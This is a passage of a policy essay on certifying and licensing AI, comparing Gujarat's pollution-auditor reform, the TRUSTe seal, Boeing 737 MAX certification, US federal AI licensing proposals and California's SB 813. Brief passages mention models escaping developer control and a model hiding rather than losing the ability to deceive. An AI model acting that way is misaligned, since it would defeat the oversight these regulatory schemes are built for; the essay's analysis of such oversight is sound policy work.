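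Pollution at factories under the new system fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water received no further treatment. These factories discharged 191 milligrams per litre on average, and the legal limit was 30.

The improvement was almost entirely in water pollution. Air pollution fell only slightly, and the change could have been chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre that worked on the experiment, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That makes the result for air sound firmer than it was. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for much of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest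 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real because those factories had broken the limits before.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases for readings less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit was unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

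Duflo and colleagues estimate the new system's extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because the costs include pollution control equipment but not the expense of running it.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately.

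Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, a year before they could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the factories they audited rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old system. That suggests the bonus helped, but all the assigned auditors became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their clients.

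Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If auditors received higher fees but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, so a law that required only random assignment might achieve less than expected.

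The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom factories choose and pay. The post called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", but conceded that the study created momentum for reform. The comparison is still relevant to other certifiers, because PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in much the same way, and developers will often choose their own notified bodies under the EU AI Act.

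### What India did next

The regulator's leaders approved changes to the scheme in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random throughout the state, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any choice. Factories pay a fixed amount for the audit. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work, but does not mention a bonus for accuracy. It is unclear whether the statewide scheme works as well as the experiment did. Duflo and colleagues had warned that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

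The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. In their grant report, reproduced by Grantome, they describe the extra inspections as a costly way to reduce pollution, because officials had to inspect and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

In August 2025 India adopted national rules for environmental auditors. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random, but leaves the size and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. Another rule lists audits for which companies choose their own auditors, so it is unclear how many audits will be randomly assigned. An official agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rule assigning this task does not specify how often the agency must repeat their measurements. The government can ban auditors who falsify or conceal data. In June 2026 the environment minister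 presented mandatory outside audits as a way to combat illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this and points out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. Among other remedies, it suggests making auditors liable for negligent or misleading reports.

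### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Gujarat's factories had to get an audit. When certification is voluntary, a certifier that checks too little can also attract dishonest businesses, which may have the most to gain from a certificate. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Insurers face it too, because charging everyone the same price tends to attract the people most likely to claim.

TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites displayed to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. To judge which were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated tests gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed programs from the sites and scanned them for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's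 advisory board.)

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a TRUSTe seal** | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| **Without one** | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a visitor more suspicious.

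The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups. The seal also seems to have got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later failed the tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did.

When an earlier version of Edelman's study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of generally good business practice. His figures show that the seal misled people who read it that way, but they don't show that 50 sites had broken TRUSTe's rules.

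TRUSTe did little to enforce those rules. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, relied heavily on their self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, it found none that required a member to change anything. Its terms also forbade users to rely on its certificates. Edelman suggested making such certifiers liable for negligence.

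A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although 287 sites are too few to establish reliably that its members were safer than average. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This took time, and applications piled up. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman drafted his study, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

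The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), which protects consumers, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews of certified businesses more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. In a settlement announced in November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to give up $200,000 in profits, which went to the Treasury, according to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). It also had to keep detailed records on its children's privacy programme for ten years. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the order did not address consequences for the companies that held the seals.

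The case concerned TRUSTe's statements about its own work. To prove it, the FTC would have needed to show only that TRUSTe had promised reviews and not done them, not that any certified site had mistreated its users. Such a case is much easier to bring than a claim for the harm a certified product causes, but the money doesn't go to anyone who was harmed.

### When someone can check the certifier

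Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could easily check a reading by visiting the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Some AI certificates could be checked in a similar way. A regulator could pay another laboratory to test the same version of a scan reader on fresh scans, and cut the certifier's fee if the certifier's figures were consistently too favorable. But no laboratory can quickly establish whether a frontier model will contribute to a rare disaster two years from now, so a certifier could be badly wrong about that and still pass every repeat check.

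Random assignment also has drawbacks when the work is complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Governments that assigned evaluators to AI companies would face the same difficulty, and would also need enough competent evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms. A lottery between only two firms would offer much less protection if both hoped to sell the developer other services.

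## Government licences for AI developers

The reforms in Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors, but private firms still did the measuring. Under a licensing system, a public agency grants approval itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines. Since 2023, American politicians and AI companies have proposed similar systems for the most advanced AI models. Unlike a small certifier, a government can afford to compensate the victims of a wrong approval. But American law rarely requires it to, and an approval can protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

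### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described what such an agency would need, including safety standards to enforce and a duty on developers to register and report. The paper suggested that the agency might require a licence to release the most capable models, and perhaps also to train them.

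In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that made advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

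Two years later they introduced a more modest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a policy framework in June 2026. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

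| Proposal | Who decides | When | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk Evaluation Act** | Department of Energy | Before release | Can keep a model off the market only if its developer won't cooperate with testing |
| **Anthropic's framework** | An agency, perhaps only through a court | After the developer and an outside evaluator have reported | Can seek fines, a ban on the developer's next models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
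| **Ban Act** | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sees plans before development and decides before public release | No release without its approval |
| **Amodei's plan** | The government, through a defined procedure | At training, internal use or release | Can block anything that poses an unacceptable risk to the public |

The Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed for testing, which could include their code, training data and the model itself. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. This would not be a licence in the usual sense, because a developer that cooperated could release its model however badly the tests went. The senators who proposed the Act meant the tests to gather evidence for a permanent system, and the department would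 have 360 days to recommend one, including licensing requirements.

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could also release a model without permission. In the version with the tightest limits on officials, the agency could step in only if reports were missing, the outside evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Officials could not act on their own view of the risk. To step in, they might also have to sue the developer, with temporary orders available in emergencies.

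A draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers is narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Imminence would be hard to show, since officials might expect a model to help terrorists without knowing who they will be or when they will strike. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

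The Ban Act comes closest to ordinary licensing. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. Development of advanced models would stop until the new department had written its rules. Nobody could get a licence for superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Violators of the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

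Amodei's plan would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales. This matters because a model could escape or be stolen before it is sold. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test each model. Amodei also wants a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would prefer a longer wait.

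### When the state pays for a wrong approval

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many injuries caused by negligent federal employees, but not for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow liability without fault. Unless Congress passes another law, a federal licensing agency can therefore be liable at most for negligence.

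*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) shows how hard it can be to hold the government liable for careless certification. In 1973 a fire started in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying to Paris, and 123 of the 134 people on board died. The airline and victims' families argued that the government had carelessly certified the 707 in 1958, because its lavatory waste bins did not meet the fire rules. But the government's inspectors only spot-checked manufacturers' work, and there was no sign that any of them had looked at the bins. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. It reasoned that relying on spot checks was a policy choice about how to use limited staff, and that judges should not second-guess it.

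Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court limited this protection. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed an oral polio vaccine, caught polio from it and became almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and had later approved the release of a batch that failed safety standards. The Court, again unanimous, let the case proceed because the exception protects only discretionary decisions, and an official has no discretion when a rule prescribes exactly what to do.

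Suppose an AI licensing law forbade the agency to license a model before receiving the results of a test of whether it could help with biological weapons. If an official issued the licence without the results and someone then used the model in an attack, the victims could rely on *Berkovitz*, though they would still have to prove negligence and causation. If the official had read the results and wrongly judged the risk acceptable, *Varig* would probably bar their claim.

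Most of the powers in the recent proposals are discretionary. Under Amodei's plan, whether a risk is "unacceptable" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's framework lists specific violations but says the agency "may" pursue remedies for them, so the agency would probably also be immune if it did nothing. Legislators who want courts to hold an agency to account would have to write duties that officials cannot waive.

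### When approval protects the maker

Most American injury claims rest on state law, which federal law can override. Lawyers call this preemption. If Congress bars states from adding to a federal safety requirement, a court may treat a jury's verdict against a manufacturer as an added requirement and throw out the claim. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 contain such a bar, and two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic show that whether a claim survives can depend on the kind of approval the device received.

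In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had let Medtronic sell it because it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average and compared a new device with an older one without establishing that either was safe. The Supreme Court allowed her claims against Medtronic to proceed.

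In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a man's artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, but the family blamed its design and labelling. This time the device had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA spends about 1,200 hours weighing a device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change the design in ways that affect safety. The Court ruled eight to one that premarket approval imposes federal requirements and that a jury could not add to them. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

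Justice Scalia, for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it saved, whereas the FDA considers both. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after injuries from a contraceptive device, and doubted that it had meant to take away their right to compensation. Scalia's argument is reasonable if the FDA knows as much as the manufacturer. It is weaker when a danger appears only after approval, because the company will usually learn of it first.

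*Riegel* and *Varig* together can leave a patient with nobody to sue, even if a careful agency would have rejected the device. Congress can prevent this by creating a compensation fund, as it did in 1986 when it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers. A tax on vaccines finances that fund, which compensates people without requiring proof of fault. Congress can also leave out the preemption clause that it included for devices, as it did in the law on medicines. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not bar a claim by a musician who had lost her arm.

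The Risk Evaluation Act has no preemption clause either. Anthropic's framework says that compliance should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei takes the same position. Even if the Act had a clause like the one for medical devices, *Riegel* would fit AI badly, because the Court relied on the manufacturer selling almost exactly the device that the FDA had approved, whereas AI developers often change their models after release.

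### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator short of staff or expertise may delegate part of its work to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has long done so. Since 2009, a unit of employees paid by Boeing has checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a single sensor showed it pointing too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing all 157 on board.

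FAA engineers had planned to do their own review of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, but the agency later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. Meanwhile, Boeing made the software much more powerful. At first it worked only at high speed and could tilt the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing let it work at low speed too and tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees.

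According to Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company told the FAA staff who judge airworthiness about this change, but two of its pilots deceived a separate FAA group that decides what training airlines must give their crews. As a result, that group left MCAS out of its report, and airline pilots' manuals didn't explain it. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

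A House of Representatives committee also found a failure inside the delegated unit. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

Boeing paid most of the compensation. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the 346 people who died and a $243.6 million fine. A second agreement in 2025 added $444.5 million for the families, and a judge dismissed the criminal case that November despite some families' objections. Boeing also settled most of the families' lawsuits for undisclosed sums. Prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

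The FAA's approval did not give Boeing the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. Federal aviation law has no equivalent clause for aircraft designs, and in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) an appeals court held that a certified design can still be defective under state law. The FAA was much safer from lawsuits, because *Varig* protects its choices about how closely to supervise a manufacturer. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

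AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate to developers' staff, who know the models best. As a partial safeguard, Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, so that some people with inside knowledge would not depend on the developer for their jobs.

### Objections to licensing

Companies may gain too much influence over the agency that licenses them, or over the law that creates it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role for this reason, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed rules. Anthropic's draft bill supports this worry, since it would give the government less power than Amodei publicly asked for a month later. Officials could also use licensing to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic suggests that the agency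 should treat equally capable models alike and that companies should be able to appeal quickly to the courts. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block models but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Approval may also be slow. A deadline helps only if the agency has enough staff, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains in its critique of a proposal for compulsory government testing. Under that proposal, the government's testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would do little to delay even dangerous models. A stricter law could forbid release until the agency had finished testing, but a useful model might then wait months for reasons unrelated to its safety. The institute suggests that the government might test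 models faster than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a licence may keep smaller competitors out. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation should not hold back small companies and researchers. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion a year on AI research. According to an analysis in Lawfare, startups argue that such exemptions do not spare them the burden. The exemption also creates a safety risk, because a small company could train a dangerous model. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to do so may fall over time, and suggests eventually basing the threshold on what models can do. The Risk Evaluation Act has no exemption based on company size, but Congress would have to pass a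 resolution to change its computing threshold.

The lack of agreed tests is a harder problem. The Ban Act would prohibit models with "precursor" traits of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would need a way to tell whether a model had lost the ability to deceive or had only stopped showing it.

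Lifland thinks contested judgements about particular models are unavoidable at present, and prefers to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. An agency could enforce that limit without predicting what any one model will do. A licence can also depend on facts that officials can check, such as whether the developer has secured the model against theft and completed the required tests. If officials failed to check them, victims could sue under *Berkovitz*. But if a licence depended only on such facts, a developer who met the requirements would still get approval for a dangerous model.

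### The bills in Congress

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. As of June 2026, the Risk Evaluation Act had not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee in September 2025, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A longer draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a similar evaluation programme. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Act, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

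Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want AI legislation but may meet resistance from President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. His administration has nevertheless become more active. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes restrictions the government imposed on two of Anthropic's models over the company's objections. It also describes an executive order under which developers can choose whether to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before their wider release.

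## California's SB 813 and other state laws

A government that licenses AI itself has to hire people who understand the technology and keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed leaving most of that work to licensed private firms. In March 2025, California's SB 813 proposed a version of their idea that would have protected certified AI from most injury lawsuits. The bill no longer included that protection when the governor signed it in September 2026. The law requires a state agency to decide who is qualified to assess AI, but developers don't have to get an assessment.

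### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes splitting a regulator's job between the government and private firms. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for delivery robots, and license private regulators that can achieve them. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and check that their customers follow them. Every company in the market would have to buy these services but could choose its regulator. If a private regulator failed to deliver the outcomes, the government could withdraw its licence.

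Competition should reward a private regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the same accident rate. It could also reward one that overlooks accidents, so the government has to measure outcomes itself. It can do this for delivery robots, which would have many small accidents, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once in decades. There, the government would have to judge the private regulator's methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped not to need.

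Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned to put a version of this model into law and sponsored SB 813. (In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it.) Its version differed from Hadfield and Clark's in two important ways. The certifiers would write their own standards, and the state's attorney general could accept or reject a certifier's plan but not change it. Certification would also be voluntary for developers, so the bill offered them protection from lawsuits as a reason to pay for it.

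The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, notes that Fathom hoped to become a certifier, which gave it a stake in the bill. Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

### The successive texts

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text on 26 March 2025, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The new text made certification an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats a claim even if the victim proves everything else. The defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage if the AI was certified when the injury happened, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysts called this "civil immunity".

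McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and from 1 May 2025 the bill instead offered developers a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. Another committee held the bill back that month, and the version that returned on 5 January 2026 no longer included the presumption.

Legislators kept amending the bill until days before the final vote. In July 2026 they added a clause about the use of audits as evidence in court. In late August they removed a planned seven-member safety commission, which an Assembly committee had expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The Assembly passed the final text 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. The governor signed it on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes.

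### One death under three versions

The Senate analysts illustrated the first version with a self-driving car. Their example, with a few details added, also shows how the later versions differ. A developer sells a certified driving program to a taxi company after carelessly skipping most of the program's night-time tests. The company's staff notice that the cars sometimes brake late for people in the dark, but the company puts them on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and her family sues.

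Under the March 2025 text, the family would probably recover nothing from either company. Both were careless, and the taxi company was arguably reckless, but neither meant to hurt anyone. The text didn't limit the defence to AI companies, so a careless certifier could have tried to use its own certificate as a defence. The analysts noted that the bill's only penalty for the certifier was the loss of its designation. This is close to the outcome Brundage and colleagues warn against, in which a victim can recover from neither the developer nor the auditor.

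The May 2025 text protected only developers, so the family could sue the taxi company as if the certificate did not exist. If they sued the developer, they would need evidence to contradict the presumption of reasonable care, such as records showing that the tests were missing. This would add little to their burden, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have mattered most to a family that couldn't get the developer's records.

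Under the enacted law, the developer has no presumption in its favour. If someone has audited the program under a standard identified through the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the family's case. The developer could tell the jury about the audit, and the family could reply that it never covered night driving. The clause applies to any such audit, whether or not the program did well, so the audit would help the family if the auditor had reported the braking problem and the developer had ignored it.

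### What the law asks of certifiers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misleading reports and poor record-keeping.

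Developers can pay the IVOs that assess them, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A draft of 24 August required IVOs to have no financial dependence on the companies they assess. Two days later, the final text dropped the word "financial" and expressly allowed the payments. Banning payments that depend on the result is useful, but it wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, where a factory could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

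The law also gives the public less information about IVOs than earlier drafts would have. Until June 2026, the bill required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments to the legislature and keep all related documents for ten years. An IVO's annual report must now describe its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but not how the systems it assessed performed. The ten-year rule is also gone, which could matter to victims, since the French claims against TÜV Rheinland depended heavily on old records.

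Earlier drafts also let the state revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had approved caused serious harm. The final version allows revocation only for failings in the certifier's own work or conduct.

The law neither makes IVOs liable to injured people nor protects them from liability, so the pedestrian's family would have to rely on ordinary California law. *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969) provides some precedent for such a claim. A woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, and a California appeal court let her sue the publisher for negligently endorsing them. But the court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, which would have made it responsible for the defect even if it had not been negligent.

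The shoe buyer had relied on the seal, but a pedestrian would not have relied on a certificate, so the pedestrian's family would need a different argument. They would have to argue that the IVO had taken on safety work for the developer and therefore owed a duty of care to the people that work was meant to protect. California courts accept that kind of argument in some circumstances, but it is uncertain how they would apply it to an AI certifier.

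A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The governor signed it the same day.

### The dispute over the shield

According to the bill's March 2025 text, less risk of lawsuits would encourage investment, and the prospect of legal protection would encourage developers to take more care. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought government agencies would struggle to keep up with AI, while independent experts could update standards quickly.

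The Senate analysts replied that a developer with immunity has little reason to look for new dangers once it is certified. A company like the taxi firm would have even worse incentives. It would be liable only for intentional misconduct, so it would be safer not to investigate, because what it learned might help to prove intent. The analysts also feared that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards.

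Consumer groups argued, using an extreme example, that the shield would protect the developer of an armed AI drone from liability if the drone accidentally shot down an airliner, even if the attorney general had begun removing the certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued more persuasively that courts already let a company defend itself by showing that it followed good industry standards. A developer that meets a certifier's strict standards can therefore use that existing defence, and a developer that meets only lax standards doesn't deserve a special one.

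That is persuasive, but it leaves developers with less reason to pay for a voluntary audit. Fathom expects them to do so for a market advantage, and the Senate analysts thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. The TRUSTe privacy seal is a discouraging precedent because it was voluntary, had weak checks, and attracted a disproportionate share of untrustworthy websites.

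A state can instead make audits compulsory. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers of large models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Those developers would need an auditor even if the audit gave them no advantage in court.

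### The software industry's objections

Industry groups opposed even the version that offered immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on the work of established standards bodies such as ISO. Fathom argued that IVOs could create a national standard in practice while Congress failed to act, but TechNet predicted that developers would face conflicting requirements in different states.

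The Business Software Alliance (BSA) opposed the bill to the end. In its letter of 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it objected that the state would be endorsing certifiers before deciding which AI needs outside checks. It also pointed out that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, recognised accreditation or independently tested methods. The final text did not fix this serious weakness, though the agency could still add such requirements when it writes the criteria.

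The BSA also worried that if the clause on audits as evidence leads courts to treat an audit as relevant, companies may feel they have to get one in case they are sued. In its letter, it asked for a rule that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The enacted law provides only that it does not create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, so a victim's lawyer could still ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its competitors paid for. The BSA is probably right that this would put pressure on developers, but that pressure could also make a voluntary scheme work without taking anything away from victims.

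Anthropic, however, supported the final bill because it let IVOs test advanced models directly, whereas ordinary AI audits examine a company's internal controls. OpenAI, which the BSA lists as a member, said it would prefer mandatory assessments under federal law but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

Some of SB 813's opponents also wanted auditors to face stronger consequences. In a letter about AB 1405, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups argued that AI auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence". Under SB 813, an IVO can lose its designation, which would hurt its reputation, but the bill adds no legal claim for negligence.

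### Ohio, Minnesota, Connecticut and Virginia

Other states have considered similar schemes, and two bills would give developers the kind of protection that California removed. (Congress is considering federal licences for IVOs, and whether to give them immunity.)

| | Is taking part voluntary? | What developers gain | What IVOs risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ohio HB 628** | Yes | A presumption against liability that is hard to rebut | Losing their licence, including when a system they verified causes material harm | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
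| **Minnesota SF 4636** | Yes | A presumption against liability, with no stated test for rebutting it | The same as in Ohio | Introduced in March 2026 |
| **Connecticut's pilot** | Yes | No legal protection in the official summary | No penalty in the official summary | Passed in 2026 |
| **Virginia's study law** | No scheme yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | In force since July 2026 |

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* protects defendants much more strongly than the presumption California considered. The protection applies if the injury came from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified. The victim must then prove that the defendant committed one of six kinds of misconduct and that this caused the injury. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The six kinds include recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding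 newly discovered risks from it and failing to make the repairs it demanded, but not ordinary carelessness.

In Ohio, the pedestrian's family could therefore win against the taxi company if it had hidden the late braking from the IVO. They would probably lose against the developer if it had told the IVO everything, including how few night tests it had run. This rewards companies for being honest with the certifier, which is an advantage over California's March 2025 text. But if the IVO knew about the problem and approved the program anyway, the family might have nobody to sue, because the bill doesn't clearly exclude the IVO from the presumption.

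The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) copies much of this scheme but leaves out the list of misconduct and the higher standard of proof. Courts would have to decide how much evidence a victim needs.

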